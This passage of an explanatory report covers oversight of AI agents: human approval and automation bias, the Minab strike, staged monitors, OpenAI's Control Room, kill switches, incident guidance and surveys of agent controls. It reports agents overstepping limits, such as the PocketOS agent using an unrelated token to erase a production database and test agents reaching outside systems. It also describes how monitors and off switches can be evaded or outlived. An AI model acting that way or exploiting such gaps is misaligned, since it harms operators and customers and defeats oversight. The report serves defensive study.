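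In auto mode, the classifier replaces the human approver. It blocks flagged actions, and the software prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier's published error rates can also be used to estimate what would happen if a company sent flagged requests to human reviewers instead. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 daily requests are dangerous and each review takes five minutes.

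| Requests that people review | Reviews a day | Reviewers needed | Dangerous requests that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20,000 | 209 | 0 |
| Those the quick filter flags | about 1,720 | 18 | 1.3 a day |
| Those both stages flag | about 97 | 1 | 3.4 a day |

With the slower stage, the company needs 17 fewer reviewers, but about two additional dangerous requests a day go through unseen. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the requests can do. Deleting two test files a day would be a nuisance, but making two wrong payments a day could cost more than the reviewers' salaries.

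The last row also rests on little evidence, because Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate behind it on only 52 real cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

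Selection probably also makes reviewers more alert, because people tend to look harder when they are more likely to find something. About one in six of the requests that both stages flag would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all requests.

### How often people catch mistakes

A reviewer who sees a dangerous request may still approve it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for problems because the machine hasn't raised an alarm. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias in its human oversight requirements for high-risk systems.

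Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to the same events 97% of the time.

Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

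Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment on permission prompts for AI agents. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions for a research vendor, which replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

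The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 0.6 percentage points more of the commands than the classifier alone.

These testers weren't working on their own code and lost nothing if the command ran, so developers with real projects at stake would probably refuse more often. Anthropic also gains from the result, because customers get more work out of Claude when it stops to ask less often. But neither point easily explains why the testers got worse as the session went on.

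If reviewers did no better than these testers, sending flagged requests to a person would stop only about two of the company's 20 dangerous requests a day. Blocking everything both stages flag would be safer, but it would also refuse about 80 harmless requests a day.

#### What users approve

Data from ordinary use is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. A high rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would accept nearly all of them.

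The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. Many of those rejections are presumably about taste or cost, not danger, but they suggest that people engage with proposals that are rare and describe something they understand.

Many users also switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for operating-system commands. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules let the AI run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

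As people gain experience with an agent, they seem to move from approving individual actions to supervising the agent. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by Blockchain News, found that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching closely, but interrupting is also the main way to refuse an action once the prompts are off.

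Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the work they were doing.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's campaign against Iran tested human approval in a setting where mistakes kill people. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the data company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, and proposes which unit should strike a target and how. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*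 (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within about a month.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target, because many officers can work at once and can start before the war begins. In one eight-hour shift, 63 officers could review 1,000 targets between them, spending half an hour on each.

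Other evidence suggests that reviews were short. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check the intelligence behind each target. Palantir representatives told Janes, a defence publication, that the company's platform can automate the steps around a human's approval, up to the link with the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet. This design still requires a person's approval, but giving it can take seconds.

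One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They described these events:

1. US databases listed the site as a military facility, although by 2017 walls separated the school from the neighbouring base.
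2. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
3. Staff fed the outdated record into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day.
4. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why they thought it would.

The users who expected a warning seem to have made the same mistake as the students in the flight task, who assumed nothing was wrong because no alert appeared.

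Most of what a reviewer needs was missing. The record was wrong, and the pace of the campaign left less time for extra confirmation. US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the strike. It is unknown whether an officer could have held the target back without consequences.

#### Who says what about the cause

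Reports differ on how much AI contributed to the strike. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the early speculation about AI wrong. The officials in Bloomberg's September account named over-reliance on Maven as one of three failures, alongside bad intelligence and outdated satellite images. Relying too much on software is a human error, so the two accounts conflict less than they appear to.

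Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software failed. After the strike, it added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it is not an admission of fault.

Maven also ran Anthropic's Claude. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this use had not violated the company's policies because "a human makes the final decision", a principle he thought had been followed. He also said "we don't know exactly how these models were used". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that nobody can know whether the principle was followed without knowing how the model was used.

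That goes slightly too far. A person can have reason to think an officer approved the strike without knowing what Claude contributed. Retired general David Petraeus also believes a human made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But without knowing what information the officer got from the software, neither man can judge whether the approval was informed.

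The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and several facts that matter for judging human approval remain unestablished:

- Whether Claude had any part in selecting the school. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI, as Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reported.
- Who approved the target, how long that person had, and whether Maven displayed the age of the record.
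- Whether officers working without Maven would have made the same mistake, given that the database was already wrong.

### Does approval protect people or shift blame?

The best argument for approval is that people know things no record contains. A colleague from the personnel department would have recognised the headcount plan in Wu and Gong's onboarding folder. Kaptein and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of approval, accept that a person who sees an agent's full path can exercise judgement that no formal policy can replicate. Approval also makes a named person answerable for the decision, and someone who may have to explain a payment to an auditor has a reason to check it before approving it.

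Critics reply that holding people answerable without giving them real control is unfair and can make the system less safe. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The public statements on Minab leave an officer in roughly that position. Palantir points to the government's data and Amodei points to the human decision, which leaves the person who approved the target to answer for a record they probably didn't write and software they didn't design. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warned that faster targeting could turn human decisions into a "rubber stamp".

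Permission prompts can shift blame in a milder way. If a coding agent asks before every command and one of them deletes a database, the developer can point out that the user approved it. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts place the burden of review on users, who may face hundreds of security decisions a day.

But blame can also fall on the institution that set the pace and staffed the reviews. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab, and faulted the country for not doing everything feasible to verify the target. Removing the approver would not have corrected the database, and it would have removed the last chance for someone to notice the school.

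Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks a decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. Companies that deploy AI can also check the decisions of the people who approve its actions. A company could add harmless copies of dangerous requests to its reviewers' queue and count how many they refuse, much as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons among the real X-rays.

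If reviewers refuse only 14% of the test requests, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, their approval is mostly a formality. The company should then send them fewer requests with better information, or have software block the worst ones. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which are usually rare enough for a person to check each one carefully.

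## Detecting, stopping and undoing unwanted actions

Permissions, filters and human approval all let some harmful actions through. A company then has to notice what its agent has done, stop it from doing more, and repair the damage. Much of this depends on what the company set up beforehand, such as action logs and backups.

### What a useful log records

Suppose a customer of Priya's electricity company complains that he received a disconnection warning even though he had paid his bill. Priya finds one line in the log: "09:42, invoice assistant, letter sent". She can't tell from this whether the assistant misread an invoice, followed an instruction hidden in an email, or did what a colleague had asked. A more useful log would let her find out which of these happened.

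| What the log records | What staff can find out |
|---|---|
| The user, the agent and the credential | On whose authority the agent acted |
| The versions of the model, system prompt and tools | Whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Everything the model read before acting | Whether someone had planted an instruction |
| The exact tool call and its result | What the agent changed |
| Each check that ran, its result, and anyone who approved | Whether a control failed or nobody had applied one |
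| An identifier for the task that led to the action | What else the same task started |
| The earlier value of anything the agent changed | How to put it back |

The task identifier and the earlier values are worth keeping, even if they seem dispensable, because someone may need them to undo an action. A model's own explanation of its actions is also worth keeping, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

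The agent should be able to add to the log but not change or delete entries, because otherwise it could remove the evidence of its own mistakes. A log this detailed also contains customers' data, so the company has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

Usually no single company has the full record of an incident, because the developer knows which version of the model ran and the deployer knows what the tools did. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

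### How a live monitor works

A live monitor is software that examines an agent's activity while the agent is still working. Having a powerful model study every action would be expensive, so monitors often work in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the one it uses when training and testing its strongest models:

1. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, much like the probe in Anthropic's weapons filter.
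2. If a detector fires, automated investigators that use more computing examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of its actions. They look for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of surfacing a concern.
4. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
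5. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule in step 5 is good because, unlike in ordinary supervision, doubt leads to a pause. But if both half-hours run out, an agent that acts every ten seconds takes another 360 actions before anyone pauses it.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic's newest weapons filter probably adds far less, but it checks a single exchange at a time, while OpenAI's investigators may have to read hours of work. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, so the overall increase in computing is unknown.

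OpenAI has also built a monitor for long sessions that can pause the agent and ask the user to review its actions. If the alarm is false, the user can let the agent continue. This is cheaper than having OpenAI's staff investigate, but it relies on the same users who accept nearly every permission prompt.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning miss some misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intent, according to OpenAI research reported by The Next Web.

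### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, and 100 of them break a rule. Its monitor catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other actions.

| | Violations | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 8.7% of the alarms are real, or about one in 12. This happens because there are 999 harmless actions for every violation, so even a low error rate on harmless actions produces far more alarms than the violations do. In general:

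share of alarms that are real = r × s ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of actions that are violations, s is the share of violations the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags.

Catching more violations barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If the monitor caught 99% of violations, the share would be 9.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to almost half. Anthropic's two-stage classifier for Claude Code has a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, but it misses more of the dangerous actions.

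As agents commit fewer violations, a smaller share of alarms is real. If the same company's agents committed only ten violations a day, about one alarm in 106 would be real.

#### Staffing

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company needs 91 hours of work a day, or 12 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. They would spend 83 of those hours on false alarms. Agents also run at night, so some reviewers must work then. A reviewer who has just dismissed eleven false alarms may well dismiss the next alarm without much thought.

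#### Automatic blocking

The company could instead block every flagged action automatically. Let L be the average loss from a violation that goes ahead, and C the average cost of blocking a harmless action. Blocking is worthwhile if:

95 × L > 999 × C

This means automatic blocking is worthwhile only if a violation costs at least 10.5 times as much as a wrongful block. If holding up a harmless payment costs £10, the average bad payment would have to lose more than £105. Automatic blocking makes little sense for a rule about the tone of an email.

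Ending the whole task at every alarm is much more disruptive. If a harmless task takes 50 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster around certain kinds of work, so fewer tasks would stop overall, but some kinds might almost never finish. A company can reduce the disruption by holding back a single doubtful action and ending the task only on stronger evidence.

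### Why one off switch may not be enough

Suppose Priya now discovers that the invoice assistant has used an outdated list and is sending warnings to hundreds of customers who have paid. By the time she presses "stop", the assistant has handed part of the list to a second agent, queued letters in the mailing system, scheduled a follow-up for tomorrow, and marked each customer as "warned" in the billing database.

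| What staff do | What it ends | What can continue without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the process | The assistant's own work | Anything it has already started elsewhere |
| Revoke its credentials | Access by anything using its tokens or certificate | Requests that other systems have already accepted |
| Cancel delegated work | The second agent, the queued letters and tomorrow's follow-up | Consequences of the letters already sent |
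| Reverse the effects | The false "warned" entries and, with an apology, some of the harm to customers | Anything nobody can take back |

If Priya's colleagues skip the last step, another program could read the "warned" entries two weeks later, when no agent is running, and disconnect people who have paid.

Revoking a token may also take time to have effect. Many services accept a token if its signature is valid and it hasn't expired, without asking the issuer whether it has been revoked. At these services, a five-minute token keeps working for up to five minutes after staff revoke it, and a one-day token for up to a day.

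#### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI told Democrats in the US House of Representatives in September 2026 that it was building an automated shutdown capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). In November it described a system that stops models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

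凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitor sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to remove, arises because that software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions.

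Control Room also *fails closed*. If the system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request it covers until the service returns. Otherwise, an agent or an attacker could escape the off switch by breaking it. However, a fault in Control Room also halts all of OpenAI's frontier research. That may be acceptable for a laboratory, but a similar halt would be harder to accept for a hospital's scheduling system.

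An agent can't choose its next step without model output, but a program it has already launched on another machine can keep running without the model. The switch also covers only models that OpenAI runs on those research computers. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to pay particular attention to ways an agent could copy a model's parameters or run a model where nobody is monitoring it. An agent that did either could continue after its operator had switched off the original model.

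#### Nadella's proposal

In October Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed that companies treat advanced models as they would any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's influence. According to The Next Web, the proposal was that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

A company that suspects an employee of stealing sends them home, but it also closes their accounts, cancels their company card and goes through the work they left with colleagues. Priya's company needs to take much the same steps.

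Always being able to stop an agent requires someone with authority to be available at all hours, know which of perhaps hundreds of agents is responsible, and have a switch the agent can't disable. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause damage, for example if it has taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another. Engineers can group such steps so that either all of them take effect or none do, but they have to design the system that way in advance.

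### What it takes to recover a deleted database

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, one of its coding agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it. It found a token for PocketOS's cloud service in an unrelated file and used it to erase a storage volume. The volume held the production database, which the company's customers depended on, and the backups were stored close by.

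Stopping the agent at that point could not restore the data, because a single request had already deleted it. Revoking the token could only prevent another deletion. To recover the data, the company needed a copy that the deletion hadn't affected, or help from the cloud provider.

Restoring an intact copy does not complete the recovery. If a rental business restores the previous night's backup, its staff still have to reconstruct the day's bookings from emails, payment records and calls to customers. They also have to check whether the agent used the token for anything else and find any other tokens it could have read.

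The easiest safeguards would have been set up before the agent ran. A token without permission to delete storage would have stopped the agent, and backups under a separate login would have survived the deletion. Some cloud services can also keep deleted data for several days before erasing it, which leaves time to restore it.

The case also suggests that revoking a running agent's credentials is risky, because the PocketOS agent responded to a credential problem by looking for another way to get access. Staff who revoke an agent's credentials should therefore stop its process at the same time.

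In May 2026, CISA (2026) and other security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance on adopting agents. As quoted by the AI company TinyFish, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For PocketOS, that would have meant taking time to make backups before giving an agent access to its files.

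### The federal guidance of October 2026

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported in 2026 that agents under test had reached outside organisations' systems. That October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling such events. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also suit deployers.

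The guidance defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. Those limits may be implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

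The PocketOS deletion appears to fit the definition of a control incident. If the cloud provider had refused the request, the attempt would probably have been a near-miss. The refund that a hidden instruction triggered at Priya's company would be neither, because the agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions. The distinction may not matter to a customer who loses money, but making it requires a log of what the agent read.

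Besides computer break-ins, the definition can cover an unauthorised payment, a message to an outsider or the movement of a machine. But it leaves "significant" to judgement. The agencies list severity scores as future work and advise each organisation to set its own.

The right-hand column below illustrates how a company like PocketOS might apply each practice.

| Stage | Practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
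| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Give the coding agent a login that can't delete storage |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Practise restoring the database and decide who is on call |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Raise an alarm when the agent uses a token nobody gave it |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Stage a harmless deletion attempt and see whether the alarm sounds |
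| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Preserve the log and a copy of the agent's machine |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stop the agent, its credentials and anything it has started |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Remove other tokens from its files before turning it back on |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Tell rental businesses which bookings are missing |
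| Report | 9. Notify government | Tell the authorities if the agent entered another company's system |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish the cause so that others can check their own tokens |

Most of this is ordinary security practice, and the agencies say they built on existing work such as NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). For agents specifically, they advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigured systems frequently, and to limit communication between agents so that they can't coordinate without permission. They also advise organisations to write down their responses to particular scenarios and build software to carry them out automatically.

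Hale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) describes the response stage as collecting evidence, then shutting the agent down. Following that order would be a mistake while an agent is deleting files. Pausing the machine the agent runs on and copying its contents can stop the agent and preserve most of the evidence, but any work the agent has handed to other machines has to be dealt with separately.

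Johnson reports that senior managers, once they know the risks, should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. That is sensible for a restart, when there is time to think, but an emergency stop shouldn't have to wait for an executive to respond. The agencies' own advice on rapid and automatic containment supports this.

Few companies seem ready for this. In the opinion piece *Thought for the week*, the lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) writes that many organisations have tested plans for ransomware and stolen passwords, but few have updated them for AI. A company can adapt those plans fairly easily, but it needs to add who owns the agent, which credentials the agent has and which other systems it can start.

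### Reporting incidents and warning those affected

OpenAI published its own reporting procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, in September. It covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases in which its models behave in ways it did not intend. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks.

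| Track | When OpenAI says it will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Later, with no fixed deadline |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks colleagues have wrongly decided against disclosure can appeal to senior leadership.

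The fixed deadlines are better than letting the company publish whenever it chooses. But OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, and cases that affect outsiders generally go on the slowest one. The delay is justified because publishing a weakness before the other organisation has repaired it could expose that organisation to attack, but the public may wait longest to learn about the cases that matter most to outsiders.

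OpenAI said it had observed the first six cases over the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025, eleven months before publication. If both are right, someone found that case months after it happened, which is possible only if the company kept its logs that long.

OpenAI also wants stricter rules for continuing after an incident. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and includes guidelines for investigating incidents. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those in aviation.

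#### Does the guidance neglect victims?

The agencies considered victims when they wrote the federal practices. Their definition includes incidents that affect outsiders, they advise organisations to open a channel for reports from affected third parties, and all of practice 8 concerns coordination with those parties. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed, which is wrong if it means that the agencies forgot about them.

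The objection is stronger as a complaint about power. The practices are voluntary and meant mainly for the organisations running the agents. If an agent damages a small company's server, the guidance gives that company no right to a warning, a copy of the logs or compensation. The company can ask the developer for help, but only if it knows whose agent caused the damage.

Developers can still warn people even when no law requires it. By the start of October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which quotes Reuters. CISA has separately issued guidance for defenders on AI-driven intrusions, as Eddy reported in December in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026). Organisations have to contain an intrusion whether it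 comes from a criminal or a stray test agent.

### Containment without detection

A developer can warn only the victims it knows about. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an article from the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that laboratories quickly locked down their test environments after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. Verma considers detection necessary for both containment and control.

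A network allowlist blocks a forbidden connection whether or not anyone is watching, so the claim about containment goes too far if taken literally. But without detection, the operator can't tell whether a sandbox works and has no reason to shut the system down. Someone has to find out that something is wrong before they can stop an agent, cancel the work it delegated or reverse its effects.

The events of 2026 support that part of the argument. Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model could use tools. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Such a wide range suggests that nobody had good enough records to count them.

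More monitoring will help only if the monitors work. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. This reliance makes practice 4, on validating the monitors, more important than its brief title suggests.

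Real violations are a poor test of a monitor, because the ones it misses may never be discovered. As with human reviewers, an organisation can plant harmless test cases and count how many the monitor flags, but it needs a lot of them to get a precise estimate. If a monitor flags 38 out of 40, its true catch rate for violations of that kind could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. The rate for real violations may be lower, especially if an agent is trying to hide them.

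## How many products and organisations have these controls

A company that plants test cases learns whether its own monitor works, but it rarely publishes the results. Outsiders mostly rely on product documents and surveys to find out how common a control is. In those sources, "having" a control can mean four different things. Suppose Priya's electricity company has a stop button for its invoice assistant.

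| Status | Meaning | The stop button |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Someone at the company reports that the control exists | A manager ticks "yes" in a survey |
| Documented | A public document describes it | The product's manual explains the button |
| Installed | The control is active in the system people use | An engineer finds the button enabled in the version staff have |
| Tested | Someone has tried it and recorded what happened | Staff press it mid-task and check whether the queued letters stop |

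A developer may install a control without documenting it, or document one that the customer never enables. A control that is both documented and installed may still fail. Copilot summarised confidential emails even though Microsoft's rules for them were documented and installed.

Most of the available figures are based on what organisations say about their own controls. Company surveys rely on managers' answers, and the main study of agent products relies on developers' documentation. Outside testers such as AISI and FAR.AI have tried to break safeguards directly, but only on a few models.

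### What developers document about 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It selected them from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that were open to the public, could work with little supervision, and either attracted many searches or came from a large or prominent developer. Twelve were chat products such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five were browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet, and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio.

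The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, ranging from price to emergency stops. They used public information and corrections from developers, and a second researcher reviewed every entry. They sometimes opened accounts to look at a product's interface but did not test whether any control worked.

No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). The share was much higher in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) had no public information. In these fields, business platforms lacked information for 66% of entries, browser agents for 60% and chat products for 44%. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, while Moonshot AI's and Manus' products had information in only one.

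| What the researchers found | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No documented guardrails of any kind | 9 |
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by third parties | 23 |
| Documented testing by third parties | 3 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |

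Stopping is the best-documented control in the table, but the count includes some business platforms where the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A company with one faulty agent on such a platform would have to stop the others too. Four products (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) could act on their own but had no documented stop option.

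Ten products showed detailed records of an agent's actions and reasoning, but 12 offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit.

#### Why a missing document doesn't prove a missing control

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None" when they could confirm that a feature was absent and "None found" when they had found no public information. The 135 empty safety fields are gaps in public information and do not show that 56% of the controls are missing. A developer may describe its isolation only to customers, or keep the details private to avoid helping attackers. The index also left out features of the underlying model, so an agent built on Claude could benefit from Anthropic's filters even though the index does not count them.

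HubSpot hired a security firm to try to break into Breeze, but published neither the method nor the results. Breeze's agents work mainly with a customer's own databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do elsewhere, even without a documented sandbox.

A developer with good test results has a commercial reason to publish them, so the absence of published results is some evidence, though weak, that something is wrong. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments. A bank choosing between two agents can't compare their controls if neither developer describes them, whatever the reason.

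Some of the index's entries are already out of date. It recorded three coding tools that asked for explicit confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files or running commands. Claude Code worked this way at the time, but Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, and OpenAI has added its monitor for long sessions. Both companies were already among the most open developers, so their changes are weak evidence about the products with the largest gaps.

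### What large companies say about themselves

A product's controls protect a company only if the company uses them. In September, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said it couldn't detect unauthorised AI agents in its own systems. At least 24% therefore reported having a policy but not this ability. With 202 answers, sampling error alone could move the 26% by about six points either way.

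In the same survey, 92% of companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews changed decisions. Such figures are rare, and this one supports the case for testing. However, EY sells such reviews, and the figure doesn't separate serious flaws from minor ones, such as a missing signature.

In a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers, 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Vanson Bourne, a market research company, surveyed people in North America, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa who worked for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The consultancy Avanade, whose chief executive commented on the results, probably sponsored the survey and would benefit if companies sought help with this.

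The 87% is the share of respondents who wanted improvement, not the share who lacked controls. A bank with excellent monitoring might still want to improve it, while a company that has never thought about the subject might be content. The result also depends on company size, since 90% of companies with revenue below $5 billion wanted improvement, compared with 70% of larger ones. An overall figure of 87% therefore implies that about 85% of respondents came from the smaller companies. If the two groups had been equal in size, the overall figure would have been 80%.

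More than half of the respondents said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. The share was 54% for tools that generate text or code and 59% for chatbots and virtual agents. The respondents were managers describing their own teams, so some may have been wrong about what the software could do.

In December, EY published a larger survey with the research firm Oxford Economics, covering 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. So at least 35% of organisations gave agents this authority without having all three controls across most of their agents. The 6% figure is a strict measure,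 because it excludes a company that monitors every agent but can reverse the actions of only half of them.

The headline of EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) links full coverage to financial benefit. As with Gartner's survey of governance platforms, the link may exist because well-run companies are better at both controlling agents and saving money.

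### What official statistics add

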